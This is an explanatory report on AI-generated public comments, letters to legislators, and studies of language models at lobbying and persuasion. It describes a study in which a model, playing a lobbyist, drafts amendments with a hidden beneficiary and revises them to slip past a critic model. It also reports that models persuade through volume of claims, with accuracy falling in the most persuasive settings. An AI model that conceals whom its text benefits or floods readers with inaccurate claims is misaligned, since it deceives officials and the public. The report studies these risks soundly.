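Weiss designed the experiment so that he could undo it. Each comment ended with one of ten short tags. He limited himself to about 1,000 comments to avoid overwhelming the docket, but the docket was so small that they still made up a majority. On November 4, the first business day after the comment period closed, he told CMS what he had done, gave it a list of his comments and withdrew them all. CMS was understanding and supported removing them. He left the program that filed the comments out of the published paper.

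Weiss withdrew the comments before they could influence the decision, so the experiment cannot show whether they would have changed it. His approach also raised an ethical problem, because staff and other commenters could read false testimony in the public record for several days. Asking CMS for permission first would have avoided this, but it would have warned the agency to expect a bot, and Weiss wanted to know whether the site would stop one without advance notice.

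A simple program filed the comments one at a time over a little more than four days. After 897 comments, the site stopped accepting its connection. Weiss could not tell whether CMS or a contractor was responsible for the block. The other 104 comments went through from different internet addresses.

Harvard professor Latanya Sweeney, who edited the journal that published the paper, told the Harvard Gazette that "several groups within the federal government" were making changes because of Weiss's work. She did not identify the groups or the changes, and as his editor she was not a neutral judge of his influence.

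### Febrizio's case that little had changed

The release of ChatGPT in late 2022 revived the worry that machine-written comments would overwhelm agencies. Mark Febrizio responded to this worry in a 2023 commentary for the GW Regulatory Studies Center, arguing that such comments were unlikely to cause new problems. He did not discuss Weiss's experiment.

Febrizio noted that commenters may use any tools they like and that agencies had experience grouping similar letters. He did not settle whether ChatGPT could vary its comments enough to avoid being grouped, and his argument relied mainly on the difficulty of filing them. The web form on Regulations.gov has a CAPTCHA, a puzzle meant to stop software. Organizations that file in bulk need a registered key, which limits them to 500 requests an hour, and the government can revoke it.

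Those limits would seriously hinder anyone trying to file millions of comments, but they do much less to protect a small docket. At 500 an hour, Weiss's 1,001 comments would have taken about two hours. The registration requirement is probably the stronger protection, since it lets the government trace a suspicious batch to whoever filed it.

In Febrizio's own test, as in the one in the Brookings essay, ChatGPT produced a plausible letter against a Labor Department proposal, this time on independent contractors. The letter's main complaint was that the rule would make it easier for companies to classify workers as contractors, but the department had proposed the rule to make this harder. The error suggests why such a letter may be worth little to an agency. Staff would have spotted it easily, but they could not have concluded from it that a machine wrote the letter, because people misread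 proposed rules too.

Many of the surges that officials have since blamed on AI did not require getting past the obstacles he described. *Characterizing Agentic Flooding of Government Services* (Schmitz, Hammond and Chan, 2026) collected 84 cases from 11 jurisdictions in which officials or reputable outside sources attributed a surge in demand to AI. Most involved courts, benefits and other services, but some were public consultations in Germany, Japan and Britain. In almost all the cases, people had a language model write the text and then filed it themselves, which a CAPTCHA does not and should not prevent. The study could not measure how much of any surge AI had caused.

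Agencies can struggle with the volume of submissions even when every sender is real. Anil Chaudhry, an adviser at the Department of Transportation, said that requests for information or proposals used to bring in perhaps 10 responses and now bring in 500 "because everybody puts it in a chatbot", according to FedScoop's *AI slop responses to RFPs, RFIs are overwhelming federal agencies*. He was speaking at a conference and gave round numbers, and companies hoping for a contract have more reason to write than most commenters. Still, software that groups identical letters would not help much with 500 separately worded proposals.

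Febrizio warned that states and agencies with their own comment sites could be more vulnerable, and this part of his argument has held up well. Weiss used one of those sites, and Marcum and Paine count 129 federal agencies that do not participate in Regulations.gov. In 2025, a regional air regulator in Southern California received more than 20,000 comments through an AI-powered platform, according to the Los Angeles Times opinion column *Investigate the AI campaigns flooding public agencies with fake comments* (2026).

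There is also evidence that many dockets remain largely free of machine-written text. The Technology Policy Institute's *AI Isn't Flooding FCC Comments (At Least Not Yet)* reports that an AI detector classified 131 of 144 comments from two FCC proceedings as fully human and only two as fully AI-generated. The institute had an AI model write the post. Detectors make mistakes, and both proceedings were technical and mainly attracted companies and trade groups, so nobody had much reason to fake mass participation. In one satellite company's filing, the detector marked the opening sections on the company's own circumstances as human and many of the more routine later sections as machine-written. Febrizio considered this kind of drafting help harmless.

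Help from a language model can make a comment a poorer guide to what its author understands. In *Whose voice counts?*, Arsenault and Kreps (2026) had people draft comments with and without a language model. The model made writing much easier for people at every level of education but did not improve their understanding of the policy.

Febrizio's prediction that public commenting was "unlikely to break because of ChatGPT" still looks right for federal rulemaking. His argument that the problems were not new is less convincing, because agencies' experience with form letters does not prepare them for thousands of differently worded texts from real people. By June 2026, some agencies were considering systems to screen out comments that AI might have written, according to a Bloomberg report quoted in Political Wire's *AI-Powered Emails Invade Public Comments Process* (2026).

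## Letters written by a language model to state legislators, 2020

In 2020 Sarah Kreps and Douglas Kriner, political scientists at Cornell University, sent 32,398 emails to more than 7,100 state legislators, nearly every one in the United States. Students wrote about half of the emails, and GPT-3, a larger successor to the model Weiss used, wrote the rest. Unlike Weiss's paid survey respondents, who had nothing at stake, the recipients were working politicians, and they did not know about the experiment. They answered 17.3 percent of the students' emails and 15.4 percent of GPT-3's, according to Blackwood (2023), in *Lawmakers struggle to differentiate AI and human emails*, a Cornell news release.

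### From twelve sample letters to 32,398 emails

The emails covered gun control, reproductive rights, education, health care, policing and taxes. Undergraduates from a student-run political group wrote letters taking a left-wing or right-wing position on each issue. The researchers gave GPT-3 twelve letters as samples, one for each side of each issue, then asked it for new ones with requests as simple as "write a right-wing letter on gun control". GPT-3 produced 100 letters for each side of each issue, or 1,200 in all.

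In the Brookings commentary *How generative AI impacts democratic engagement*, Kreps and Kriner describe the experiment and print the openings of two letters against gun control, one by a student and one by GPT-3. The student's letter begins with a particular television interview that had appalled the writer. GPT-3's letter thanks the legislator for serving in a time of "national turmoil" and says that many people fear they may need their Second Amendment rights in daily life. It is vaguer than the student's, but not obviously written by a machine. In The New Republic's *Here's What Happened When ChatGPT Wrote to Elected Politicians*, a former congressman writing about the experiment printed the same two openings with the labels reversed.

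The researchers invented the senders, making up names from lists of common first and last names, according to Gothamist's *Politicians can't tell the difference between AI chatbots and human constituents* (2023). They also phoned about 30 legislators' offices in seven states to ask how much email the offices received, so they could space out their own emails and avoid spam filters. A program then sent each legislator four or five emails on average, choosing at random between the students' and GPT-3's. Because the choice was random, a difference in replies too large to be chance must come from the text.

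### Reply rates by issue

The overall gap of 1.9 percentage points was small but statistically significant, meaning that chance alone would rarely produce a gap that large. In relative terms, GPT-3's emails received about 11 percent fewer replies than the students'.

The gap in reply rates came from three of the six issues. On gun control and health care, legislators answered GPT-3's emails and the students' emails at nearly the same rate. On education they answered GPT-3's more often, but chance could explain that difference. On policing, reproductive rights and taxes, the reply rate for GPT-3's emails was about four percentage points lower. Kreps and Kriner call this "only 4%" in their Brookings commentary, but if legislators answered the students' emails on these issues at about the overall rate, the reply rate for GPT-3's was nearly a quarter lower than the students'. Their conclusion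 that legislators found GPT-3's text almost as credible as the students' is fair for the first three issues but generous for the others.

It is not clear why GPT-3 did worse on those three. Its most obvious mistakes were in letters about gun control, where it did as well as the students. One began, "My name is Rebecca Johnson, and I am a single father raising a daughter." Another introduced its author as a rifle owner and hunter, then took inconsistent positions on the issue. Either such mistakes were rare or many offices did not read closely enough for them to matter.

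### What a reply shows

Kreps and Kriner borrowed their measure from studies of discrimination, in which researchers email legislators under names that suggest different ethnic or religious backgrounds and compare how often each gets a reply. Kreps and Kriner assumed that a busy office would not answer a message that was clearly robotic or nonsensical, so a reply suggests that the office treated the sender as a plausible constituent. One legislator wrote back to "Margaret", supposedly a 15-year-old whose friend had had an abortion, and thanked her for urging support for reproductive health care. Replies are better evidence than survey answers because the offices did not know that anyone was testing them and had to do some work to respond.

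But offices also answer senders they doubt. The legislator who received the single father's letter replied, "Hello Rebecca, I am confused", asked whether that was really the writer's name, and suggested meeting in person. Some offices may answer without considering the sender. In April 2026, reporters asked the office of Andrew Gounardes, a New York state senator, about fake emails in a campaign over car insurance. His spokesman soon found one that the office had already answered, according to Streetsblog's *Talk About Insurance Fraud!*. The supposed sender had written back that the email was not theirs.

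The lack of a reply is just as hard to interpret. Legislators left more than 82 percent of the students' emails unanswered, so most of the non-replies to GPT-3's emails probably had nothing to do with its writing. The students were also not the legislators' constituents. The experiment shows how much it mattered that a machine wrote one of two sets of letters from outsiders, but not how either set would have done against genuine mail from the district.

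A reply also doesn't show that a legislator's position changed. Kreps and Kriner counted replies, not votes or bills. The legislator who wrote to "Rebecca" already agreed with the letter about guns, and a politician can reply politely to someone who disagrees without committing to anything. The experiment was poorly suited to changing anyone's position because it sent legislators a random mix of left-wing and right-wing letters.

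Letters are more likely to influence a legislator through the office's count of them. The former congressman writes in The New Republic that his briefing memos before a vote usually included a tally of constituents' emails and calls. Whether an office answered an email does not show whether it added the email to such a tally. Kreps and Kriner were concerned that a campaign could make an issue look more pressing than it was by getting thousands of fake letters into the tally, but they did not observe any tallies.

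### How offices recognized outsiders

After the experiment, several legislators told the researchers what had made them suspicious. Some disregarded emails whose writers did not say they lived in the district or mention anything local. Others had so few constituents that they did not answer emails from names they didn't recognize. One legislator from a less affluent district said his constituents "write like they talk", so he assumed the more formal letters were spam or came from elsewhere.

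Most of these clues reveal an outsider rather than a machine. A Cornell student's letter to a West Virginia legislator would also come from a stranger and probably lack local detail. This may be one reason the two reply rates were so close, since the offices best at catching fakes would have ignored both kinds of letter.

Legislators from small districts are harder to deceive because they or their aides may know many of the people who write. A member of the U.S. House represents roughly 760,000 people and can't recognize them by name, and Blackwood reports that the researchers expected members of Congress to have more trouble spotting fakes. A better-prepared sender could also deceive legislators from small districts. John Kaehny, who runs the watchdog group Reinvent Albany, told Gothamist that someone could take names from a voter or marketing database. Current language models can easily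 add the name of a local school or road if asked.

Offices can still check whether the named sender exists and wrote the letter. During the car insurance campaign, an aide to the New York legislator Dana Levenberg searched a list of registered voters for the senders of several suspicious faxes and could not find them. The same check would have exposed most of Kreps and Kriner's invented constituents. It works less well when a campaign uses real names. The same Uber-funded group, Citizens for Affordable Rates, sent other legislators emails in the names of a man who had died in 2015 and of living people who said they had never sent them. The group blamed "technical anomalies". These were form emails, and nobody has shown that a language model wrote them.

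### The objection to deceiving legislators

Kreps and Kriner had to deceive legislators, because an office that knew about the experiment would have read its mail differently. The university gave the project an extra ethics review because of the deception. Legislators' offices still spent time answering the emails. If students and GPT-3 each wrote half of the emails, offices sent about 5,300 replies to people who did not exist. At ten minutes each, the replies would have taken nearly 900 hours, or an average of about seven minutes per legislator.

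Erickson (2023), a columnist and radio host, calls the legislators "victims" in *There Probably Needs to Be a Law*. He argues that the burden was worse than it looks because many state legislators have other jobs, share staff or have none, and answer their mail themselves. He learned of the study from Daniel Linville, who chaired the technology committee in West Virginia's House of Delegates. Linville complained that the professors had taken up legislators' time with fake constituents and then did not answer his questions. Erickson gets some of the design wrong. He writes that AI generated all of the messages and that students copied some out by hand, but according to the researchers, students wrote about half, and all of them were sent by email.

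His main objection does not depend on those details. The experiment itself can reasonably be defended, because the burden on each office was small and the researchers could hardly have learned the same thing openly. If Linville's account is right, ignoring a legislator who asked about it afterwards is harder to defend. Reports also differ on how many legislators were told the truth. The New Republic reported that all of them received an explanation at the end, while Gothamist reported that the researchers contacted some.

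The fake letters probably did little political harm because their positions were randomly mixed, and letters on opposite sides would roughly cancel out in a tally. But every legislator who learned of the experiment had a new reason to doubt letters from strangers.

### Doubt about genuine mail

Kreps and Kriner consider that doubt the longer-term danger. Writing to a legislator used to take some effort, so a letter showed that its author cared, and many letters on one subject showed that the subject mattered in the district. Language models remove most of that effort. Legislators who can't tell which letters are fake have good reason to give all mail less weight, so real constituents lose influence even if they wrote their letters themselves.

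In their Brookings commentary, the researchers suggest that legislators rely more on polls and town meetings. They also mention software that detects machine-written text with close to 90 percent accuracy. If it misclassified human and machine text equally often, an office that filtered mail with it would discard about 100 of every 1,000 genuine letters. Polls and meetings avoid this problem, but as substitutes for mail they serve legislators better than constituents, who cannot choose when a poll takes place or which questions it includes.

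Email is also the channel people use most. In a 2025 survey by Ohio State University's Institute for Democratic Engagement and Accountability (IDEA, 2025), about half of 219 people who had contacted a member of Congress in the past year had sent an email, and 16 percent had attended a town hall in person. In written testimony to a House subcommittee (Neblo, 2025), the institute's director estimated that only about one American adult in seven contacts their member in a given year, and said that even this volume regularly overwhelms staff.

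Kreps was fairly optimistic when the study came out. She told Blackwood that the move from paper letters to email was arguably a bigger change than the move from form emails to GPT-3, and that "we've adapted before". Legislators adapted to form emails partly by learning to ignore them. Kalman Yeger, a member of the New York Assembly, told Streetsblog that the car insurance emails were "no different from all the other robotrash we get". If offices adapt to language models the same way, democracy may well survive, as Kreps expects, but people who write to their representatives will have less influence.

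Legislative offices have since reported more AI-written mail, much of it apparently from real people. In Britain, a caseworker for a Labour member of Parliament told the Guardian that half of the emails her office receives now involve AI and that they are denser and harder to make sense of, according to Media Drum World's *AI clog* (2026). A House of Representatives official testified in December 2025 that citizens and advocacy groups were already using AI to reach Congress. Keeping Pace, a newsletter for congressional staff, said in May 2026 that AI agents, programs that carry out whole tasks unattended, were doing more and more of the outreach on behalf of constituents.

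Some offices have already stopped answering certain kinds of mail:

- Kevin McCabe, a Republican state representative from Alaska, wrote in an essay that a chatbot can produce a 2,500-word rebuttal in thirty seconds, while a legislator who takes each point seriously may need hours to check it. He still answers his email, but he will not treat "machine-generated political manifestos" as real engagement.
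- The office of Graeme Downie, a Labour member of Parliament, no longer answers campaigns that let people write to him with a click, so that staff can concentrate on individual letters, according to UA.News' *British institutions report influx of AI-generated complaints*.
- Levenberg's staff in New York unplugged the fax machine.

These are anecdotes, and the British and New York offices were reacting to volume as much as to AI, but they fit Kreps and Kriner's argument that real constituents would bear some of the harm. McCabe accepts that people may use AI to organize facts and tighten drafts, and he concedes that those who send him chatbot essays may be acting in good faith. But he treats vocabulary that does not match the named author's education or background as one sign of machine writing. A letter from a constituent with little schooling could easily fail that test if the constituent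 writes well or asked a chatbot to tidy it up.

Researchers know less about how the public reacts. Schiff, Schiff and Dietrich (2025), in *The Second Order Effects of LLMs and Generative AI on Political Communication*, plan to tell some Americans how people can use language models to write to politicians, and then ask whether email still seems worth sending. The closest existing evidence is about legislators' offices using AI to reply to constituents. In the Ohio State survey, 80 percent of respondents said that chatbots were unacceptable for matters of substance, according to the hearing record in the Committee on House Administration's *The Future of Constituent Engagement with Congress* (2026). But according to The GovLab's *Conversing with Congress*, two experiments by Kreps and Maurice Jakesch found that AI could increase constituents' trust by making replies more personal and responsive.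 People may dislike the idea of a chatbot in their representative's office and still like a reply it helped write.

Nobody appears to have repeated the 2020 experiment with a newer model. A current model would make fewer mistakes such as naming a single father Rebecca, which should narrow the gap in reply rates. But few legislators in 2020 had reason to suspect that a machine could write to them, and many now look for signs of it.

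Replies also take less work to write now, and a reply drafted by software is weaker evidence that anyone believed the letter. *Comparing Sentence-Level Suggestions to Message-Level Suggestions in AI-Mediated Communication* (2023) describes an experiment in which people answering constituents' letters could edit a complete AI-generated draft. By December 2025, 150 House members' offices had licenses for Microsoft's AI assistant, Copilot, and the House planned to offer licenses to the rest in January. It is uncertain how much offices use such tools for mail. One congressional aide told The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) that staff were still not supposed to put constituents' data into AI, though he was unsure of the rules.

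A new experiment could therefore find no gap and still not show whether offices trusted either kind of letter. To test Kreps and Kriner's warning about lost trust, researchers would have to track over several years how often offices answer letters from genuine constituents and whether they still count those letters before a vote.

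## Tests of language models at lobbying and persuasion

Besides writing letters, lobbyists find the bills and rules that matter to a client, work out whether each would help or hurt, and draft requests for changes. They also write amendments, get meetings with officials, and persuade them to adopt the amendments. Researchers have tested language models on parts of this work, mostly those that involve only text. They have studied persuasion most thoroughly, but on members of the public rather than officials, and nobody seems to have tested whether a model can get a meeting.

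### Matching bills with companies

A large company or its lobbying firm has to watch thousands of bills, most of which do not concern it. Attempts to automate this began before ChatGPT. *Which bills are lobbied?* (2020) describes programs that used the text of US bills to predict which ones had attracted lobbyists, with the predictions checked against lobbying records. Such a program can help a company find bills that interest someone, but it cannot determine whether a bill matters to that company.

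In *Large Language Models as Corporate Lobbyists* (2023), John Nay, a researcher at Stanford's center for legal informatics, asked OpenAI's GPT-3.5 whether a bill might affect a particular public company. He gave the model the bill's official title, subjects and summary, along with the company's name and the business description from its annual report to the Securities and Exchange Commission. The model had to explain its answer and rate its confidence from 0 to 100.

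GPT-3.5 correctly judged whether a bill was relevant to a company in 75.1 percent of 485 pairs. Always answering "not relevant" would have been right 70.9 percent of the time, so the model's advantage came to about 20 pairs. An earlier version of the model scored 52.2 percent, far below that baseline. GPT-3.5's confidence ratings helped only a little. It was right 79 percent of the time when its confidence was above 90, but its confidence was that high for 433 of the 485 pairs.

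Accuracy is also a poor measure of how useful such a tool would be. About 141 of the pairs were relevant. A model that found all 141 but also raised 141 false alarms would score 70.9 percent, the same as a model that found nothing. A lobbyist would much prefer the first model, because missing a harmful bill is usually far worse for a client than reading an irrelevant one.

*LegalBench* (2023), a collection of legal reasoning tests for language models, adopted Nay's task and scored it by balanced accuracy, which is the average of the share of relevant pairs and the share of irrelevant pairs that a model labels correctly. A model that always gives the same answer scores 50 percent. The GPT-3.5 model that Nay had used scored 59.1 percent. If it behaved similarly in both tests, it found only about 30 of the 141 relevant pairs and answered "not relevant" to nearly everything else. Anthropic's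 Claude-1 scored 75.8 percent. GPT-4, released less than four months after that version of GPT-3.5, scored 81.7 percent.

Current models probably do better still, but there seem to be no published scores on this task for models from 2025 or 2026. Vals AI's *LegalBench* (2026) leaderboard ranks newer models by their average score across the whole collection. On October 13, 2026, Claude Fable 5 led with 88.56 percent, compared with 80.46 percent for GPT-4 Turbo and 64.37 percent for a version of GPT-3.5. These averages are weak evidence of lobbying ability because lobbying is only one of many tasks. Nay also put his data online, so the answers may be in newer models' training data.

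Even GPT-4's score would leave a firm with many irrelevant bills to sort through. If the model were right equally often about relevant and irrelevant bills, it would wrongly flag about 1,800 of 10,000 bills that had nothing to do with a client. Nay expected much higher accuracy from a model with more information about the bill and especially about the company, information that a real lobbying firm would have.

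### Working out what the client wants

A model can correctly identify a bill as relevant to a company and still take the wrong side. Nay had GPT-3.5 write a letter to the sponsor of each bill it classified as relevant. The first letter he printed was for Alkermes, a drug company, about a bill that would have made Medicare, the public health insurance program for older people, negotiate drug prices. The model correctly identified that the bill could affect Alkermes's products. But the letter, written in the name of the company's general counsel, went against the company's interests by supporting the bill and requesting extra incentives for drug companies to negotiate.

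Nay blamed his instructions, in which he had asked for changes that would make the bill better for the company without explaining what companies usually want. He revised them to say that the client generally wanted less regulation and more profit, and that the letter should give broader reasons for its requests. The new letter still praised the bill, but it asked Medicare to consider the costs of research, manufacturing and marketing when negotiating prices, as a real drug lobbyist might well do. However, Nay had now supplied the most important judgment himself, as a general rule that does not always hold. Some companies welcome a regulation because it will cost their competitors more.

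He reported no test of the letters on legislators or professional lobbyists, so they show only that a model could draft a plausible request. Kreps and Kriner's experiment had already suggested this, since legislators answered GPT-3's letters nearly as often as students'. Systematic tests of whether models can tell which side of a bill a company should be on are harder to find. In Febrizio's informal test, ChatGPT got the direction of a Labor Department proposal wrong. Today's models would probably avoid both mistakes. A lobbyist's judgment is worth the most in harder cases, such as a bill with one helpful section and one harmful one, and there is little evidence about how models handle them.

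Models may also change a client's position while editing its text. According to The Next Web's *AI writing tools can subtly steer public opinion, Oxford study finds* (2026), researchers found that AI tools shifted the position of social media posts they edited, even when instructed not to. A lawyer checking a letter to Congress would probably catch a large shift, but Nay was more worried about small ones. He argued that firms have an incentive to supervise automated lobbying less and less. Models could then gradually push policy in directions citizens had not chosen, he argued, even if the models had no goals of their own.

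### Amendments with a hidden beneficiary

Nay also worked on a study of amendments. *Deception in Reinforced Autonomous Agents* (Dogra, Pillutla and colleagues, 2024; published in 2025 as *Language Models can Subtly Deceive Without Lying*) tested whether a model could word a change to a bill so that it favored a company without making this obvious. The study's data set, LobbyLens, contains 936 bills from Congress. Each bill is matched with between 4 and 12 companies whose business resembles its subject, for a total of 4,439 pairs.

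In each trial, one language model played a lobbyist. It proposed an amendment with a stated public purpose and a secret aim of helping its client, one of the matched companies. Another model, playing a critic, read the amendment and ranked the companies by how much they stood to gain. The main measure was how often the critic ranked the lobbyist's client first.

The critic succeeded on first drafts in 43 to 84 percent of trials, depending on the models used. The lobbyist then received the critic's explanation and could revise the amendment twice, which lowered the critic's success rate by 14 to 42 percentage points. The drop was largest for Qwen 72B, the biggest model in the main test, where the rate fell from 84 to 41 percent. That was still clearly better than the roughly 21 percent expected from random guessing.

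Most of the revised amendments still contained the intended benefit to the client. A model used as a judge detected it in 96 percent of Qwen's first drafts and 84 percent of its final drafts. Ten human evaluators gave similar ratings to a sample and considered 83 percent of the planned benefits substantial.

The study probably overstates how often the critic was deceived, because it counts every wrong guess as a deception. Companies matched with the same bill may be in similar businesses, so an amendment written for one drug maker could help another just as much, and naming the other company would be a reasonable guess. The researchers also tested models only against other models. Human drafters do mislead human legislators. A state senator wrote in The Garden Island, a Hawaii newspaper, about nearly voting the wrong way on bills whose wording misrepresented their purpose.

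The first legislator to see an amendment usually knows who brought it, so hiding the beneficiary matters more with the colleagues and staff who read the text later. These readers could use a language model as a critic too, and the results for first drafts suggest that a strong model would often identify the beneficiary. It would do worse if the lobbyist had already practiced against a similar model.

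### Persuasion trials with the public

The best evidence on persuasion comes from two sets of trials by overlapping teams at the University of Oxford, other universities and the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that studies risks from AI. In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025) had 76,977 British adults chat with one of 19 language models. The conversations covered 707 political issues and lasted nine minutes on average. In each one, the model tried to persuade the participant to agree with a political position. Participants rated their agreement with the position from 0 to 100 before and after the conversation, and the researchers compared their final ratings with those of a control group that no model had tried to persuade.

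The most persuasive developer-released model, a March 2025 version of GPT-4o, moved opinions by 11.8 points on average. Conversation accounted for a good part of such effects, since opinions moved by only about 7 points when people instead read a 200-word message written by GPT-4o or GPT-4.5. The lower figure is more relevant to letters and public comments, which cannot respond to a reader's objections. A month later, 36 to 42 percent of the effect of talking to GPT-4o remained.

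Unlike that study, *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) compared language models with people, in four experiments with 6,923 participants and 18,978 conversations. (The paper first appeared in June 2026 as *AI systems out-persuade expert humans*.) Participants chatted by text with a language model or a person without being told which. Three of the experiments measured opinions on ten British policy questions.

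The researchers recruited 56 debaters who had reached at least the semifinals of a major international competition, including four world champions. The debaters chose the issues and were paid for about eight hours of research, and the best could win £1,000. Later, 43 of them returned for coaching, where they could practice against the AI that had beaten them and see what it would have written at any point in their old conversations. The 19 professional canvassers had typically held about 10,000 conversations each.

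| Persuader | Average change in opinion (points) |
|---|---|
| Randomly recruited people | 4.7 |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 |
| Top performers in an online persuasion tournament | 7.2 |
| Elite debaters | 8.3 |
| Elite debaters after coaching | 9.7 |
| Language models | about 13 |

The researchers also estimated a separate effect for each of 275 people in the first two experiments, and none of them outperformed the models.

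In the fourth experiment, participants could give any part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. The canvassers, from a firm that had raised money for the charity for seven years, increased the average gift by 6.6 pence, while Claude Opus 4.6 increased it by 21.3 pence. The models' advantage therefore extends to real money, although people give away a pound easily when a researcher has just handed it to them.

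### Many claims, some of them false

Both studies found that models persuade mainly by making a lot of factual claims. In the 2025 trials, Hackenburg and colleagues tried eight sets of instructions. A model told to use facts and evidence was 27 percent more persuasive than one told simply to be as persuasive as it could. Telling the model to appeal to the listener's moral values worked less well than the simple instruction. Giving the model personal information about the listener added less than a point to its persuasive effect.

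Training affected persuasiveness more than model size did. Ten times as much computing power predicted a gain of 1.6 points, while two versions of GPT-4o that were probably the same size but had different later training were 3.5 points apart. The researchers also trained a program to predict which of a model's possible replies would be most persuasive. A small free model using this program did at least as well as the weaker of the two GPT-4o versions. An organization could therefore run a fairly persuasive chatbot without buying access to the best models.

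The 2026 study tested the role of information by limiting the models to the debaters' message length and speed. The debaters wrote about 54 words per message and took about 95 seconds, while the models without limits wrote 294 words in under a second. Under the limits, the models made about 12 checkable claims per conversation, down from about 37, and did no better than the coached debaters. Across 13 groups of human and AI persuaders, the average number of claims accounted for 89 percent of the differences in how persuasive the groups were.

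Automated fact-checking in the 2025 trials rated 81 percent of the models' claims as accurate, but the most persuasive settings produced less accurate claims. The March 2025 version of GPT-4o was accurate 62 percent of the time when told to use facts and evidence, compared with 78 percent under other instructions. The researchers estimated that the most persuasive combination of model, training and instructions would move opinions by 15.9 points, with about 30 percent of its claims inaccurate.

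Making false claims did not seem to help persuasion. When the researchers told one model to invent information, it made more false claims but did not become more persuasive. The errors look more like a side effect of producing so many claims. Participants were poor at noticing them. In the 2026 study, whether people thought their partner had lied was almost unrelated to the share of the partner's claims that were false.

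### Officials with staff, positions and memories

No comparable trial appears to have tested models on legislators, regulators or their aides. The results probably apply only partly to these groups, because lobbying lacks some of the conditions that helped the models most.

One of these conditions was speed, because the human persuaders could not paste in prepared text or type while waiting for a reply and had to compose everything during a conversation of about 14 minutes. A lobbyist normally arrives with a briefing paper, which can easily contain 37 claims, and the official's staff can take several days to read it. A model's ability to write 294 words in a second matters much less if both sides can prepare, though the model would still write the briefing paper more cheaply.

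Officials also have people to check what they hear, and on a contested bill the other side will be eager to point out mistakes. Participants in the trials heard from one persuader at a time, with no opponent. According to Hackenburg and colleagues, the models led human persuaders by 7.0 points among participants who knew relatively little about an issue and by 5.4 points among those who knew more. This small difference suggests that expertise alone would not make officials immune, but even a well-informed survey participant knows far less than an aide who has worked on the same law for ten years.

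Survey participants can also change their minds without consequences. Among those who at first opposed the assigned position, 48 percent supported it after talking to a model, compared with 24 to 34 percent after talking to a person. A legislator who changed sides might have to explain it to party leaders, donors and voters. A conversation was unlikely to change the positions of the FCC commissioners who split along party lines over net neutrality. But officials often have no settled view of technical provisions and may need a company's facts, so if models can change official decisions by argument alone, they are most likely to do so there.

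The effect of a conversation can also fade before a decision is made. The researchers contacted participants again in September 2026, five to ten months after their conversations about policy. The models' effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect was no longer detectable. Many bills and rules take longer than five to ten months to be decided. A lobbyist can respond by talking to the same people again, and a model could do so at very little cost, but nobody knows whether repeated conversations sustain the effect.

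False claims also do more damage when an organization has to return to the same people. *Artificial Influence* (2023) lists a lack of reputational concerns among the reasons AI systems might persuade better than people. That may be true of a single conversation with a stranger. But an aide who discovers that almost a third of the claims in a memo are wrong has good reason to ignore the next one, and the client's reputation suffers even if the model has none. The settings that worked best in the trials could therefore be among the worst for a company that needs the same committee's support every year.

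The trials also left out the people officials are most used to hearing from. Hackenburg and colleagues acknowledge that experienced negotiators or politicians might do better than the persuaders they recruited, and that the models' advantage may not extend to persuaders the audience already knows and trusts. Lobbyists are often experienced, and are often already known and trusted by the officials they lobby.

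The results apply more directly to the public, but a company could use them to influence officials indirectly. It could have a chatbot persuade people who then write to officials under their own names, with views they really hold. Earlier research cited in the 2026 study found that AI could get people to sign petitions, although information-heavy conversations were less effective at producing political action than at changing opinions. The company would also have to find people willing to discuss its bill with a chatbot for 14 minutes without being paid.

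### Bargaining and access

Several parts of a lobbyist's work remain largely untested, such as deciding which legislator to approach first, building a coalition with companies that want slightly different things, or giving up one provision to save another. LobbyLens includes repeated exchanges, but the critic has no votes to trade and nothing to ask for in return. No test seems to cover the whole process from finding a bill to changing it. Mistakes early in that process could be harmful, since a more persuasive version of the first Alkermes letter would only have hurt the company more.

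The largest gap in this research is access to officials. No published experiment appears to compare how well a language model and a lobbyist can get a company a meeting, a returned phone call or an early look at a draft rule. Kreps and Kriner came closest by accident, when a legislator offered to meet the fictional "Rebecca". But that legislator thought he was writing to a voter who agreed with him, and a company asking for a favor can expect a different response.

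An experiment on access to officials would be fairly easy to design. Researchers could have real organizations request meetings, choose at random whether a model or a lobbyist wrote each request, and count the meetings granted. Unlike the 2020 study, this would not require inventing people. However, it would measure only the effect of the writing, which may be small. Officials have limited time, so if every organization can send an excellent request, they have to choose on other grounds. They may favor a lobbyist who used to work in their office, a company that employs people in the district, or a donor.

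Nay thought that campaign donations were arguably more influential than any of the language tasks he studied. A language model cannot supply donations or old friendships, but an organization with enough money could hire a lobbyist who has the connections and use software for most of the reading and drafting.

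## The campaign against Southern California's gas appliance rules, 2025

In 2025, a consultant for opponents of two Southern California air pollution rules hired CiviClick, a Washington company that advertises AI tools for advocacy campaigns. The consultant, Matt Klink, was a partner at one of California's largest lobbying firms. CiviClick's platform sent the regional air regulator more than 20,000 emails against the rules. The regulator's board rejected the rules that June by seven votes to five. Nobody has established that the emails were AI-generated or that they caused the result, though many later accounts claim both.

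### What the district proposed

The South Coast Air Quality Management District regulates air pollution for more than 17 million people in Los Angeles, Orange, Riverside and San Bernardino counties, the smoggiest region in the country. Gas furnaces and water heaters emit nitrogen oxides, which help form smog. The district's staff spent nearly two years designing two rules, 1111 and 1121, to move buyers toward electric models.

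The rules combined sales targets for manufacturers with a fee on each gas appliance. Zero-emission models would have had to make up 30 percent of a manufacturer's sales from 2027, 50 percent from 2029 and 90 percent by 2036, according to Floodlight's *California board hits pause on plan to phase out gas appliances*. Manufacturers that kept within the targets would still have paid $100 for each gas furnace and $50 for each gas water heater. Sales beyond the cap would have cost them $500 and $250. Households could have gone on buying gas appliances, probably at higher prices. The district expected the rules to affect about 10 million appliances and prevent about 2,500 premature deaths. It also estimated $25 billion in savings on health costs between 2027 and 2053, according to Takemura, in *Did fake comments sink SoCal clean heat rules?*

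Opponents had won concessions before the vote. Industry lobbying had already "heavily weakened" the proposal, according to *Supervisor Holly J. Mitchell’s Statement on AQMD Ruling* (2025), issued by her office. Mitchell, a member of the district's board who supported the rules, called the final version a compromise. Floodlight reports that staff had made numerous changes to answer concerns about cost. Mary Nichols, a former chair of California's state air board, wrote in the Los Angeles Times that the district had watered the rules down "to near-toothlessness". That seems exaggerated for rules with a 90 percent sales target, and Nichols, like Mitchell, wanted them to pass. But the accounts agree that the rules were changed, since Klink also recalls staff amending them halfway through his campaign.

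### Two rounds of emails

Most of the public information about the campaign's methods comes from an advertisement, a sponsored interview published in August 2025 in Campaigns and Elections, a magazine for political consultants. In the interview, *How a David vs. Goliath Policy Fight in California*, Klink and CiviClick's chief executive, Chazz Clevinger, explain how they won.

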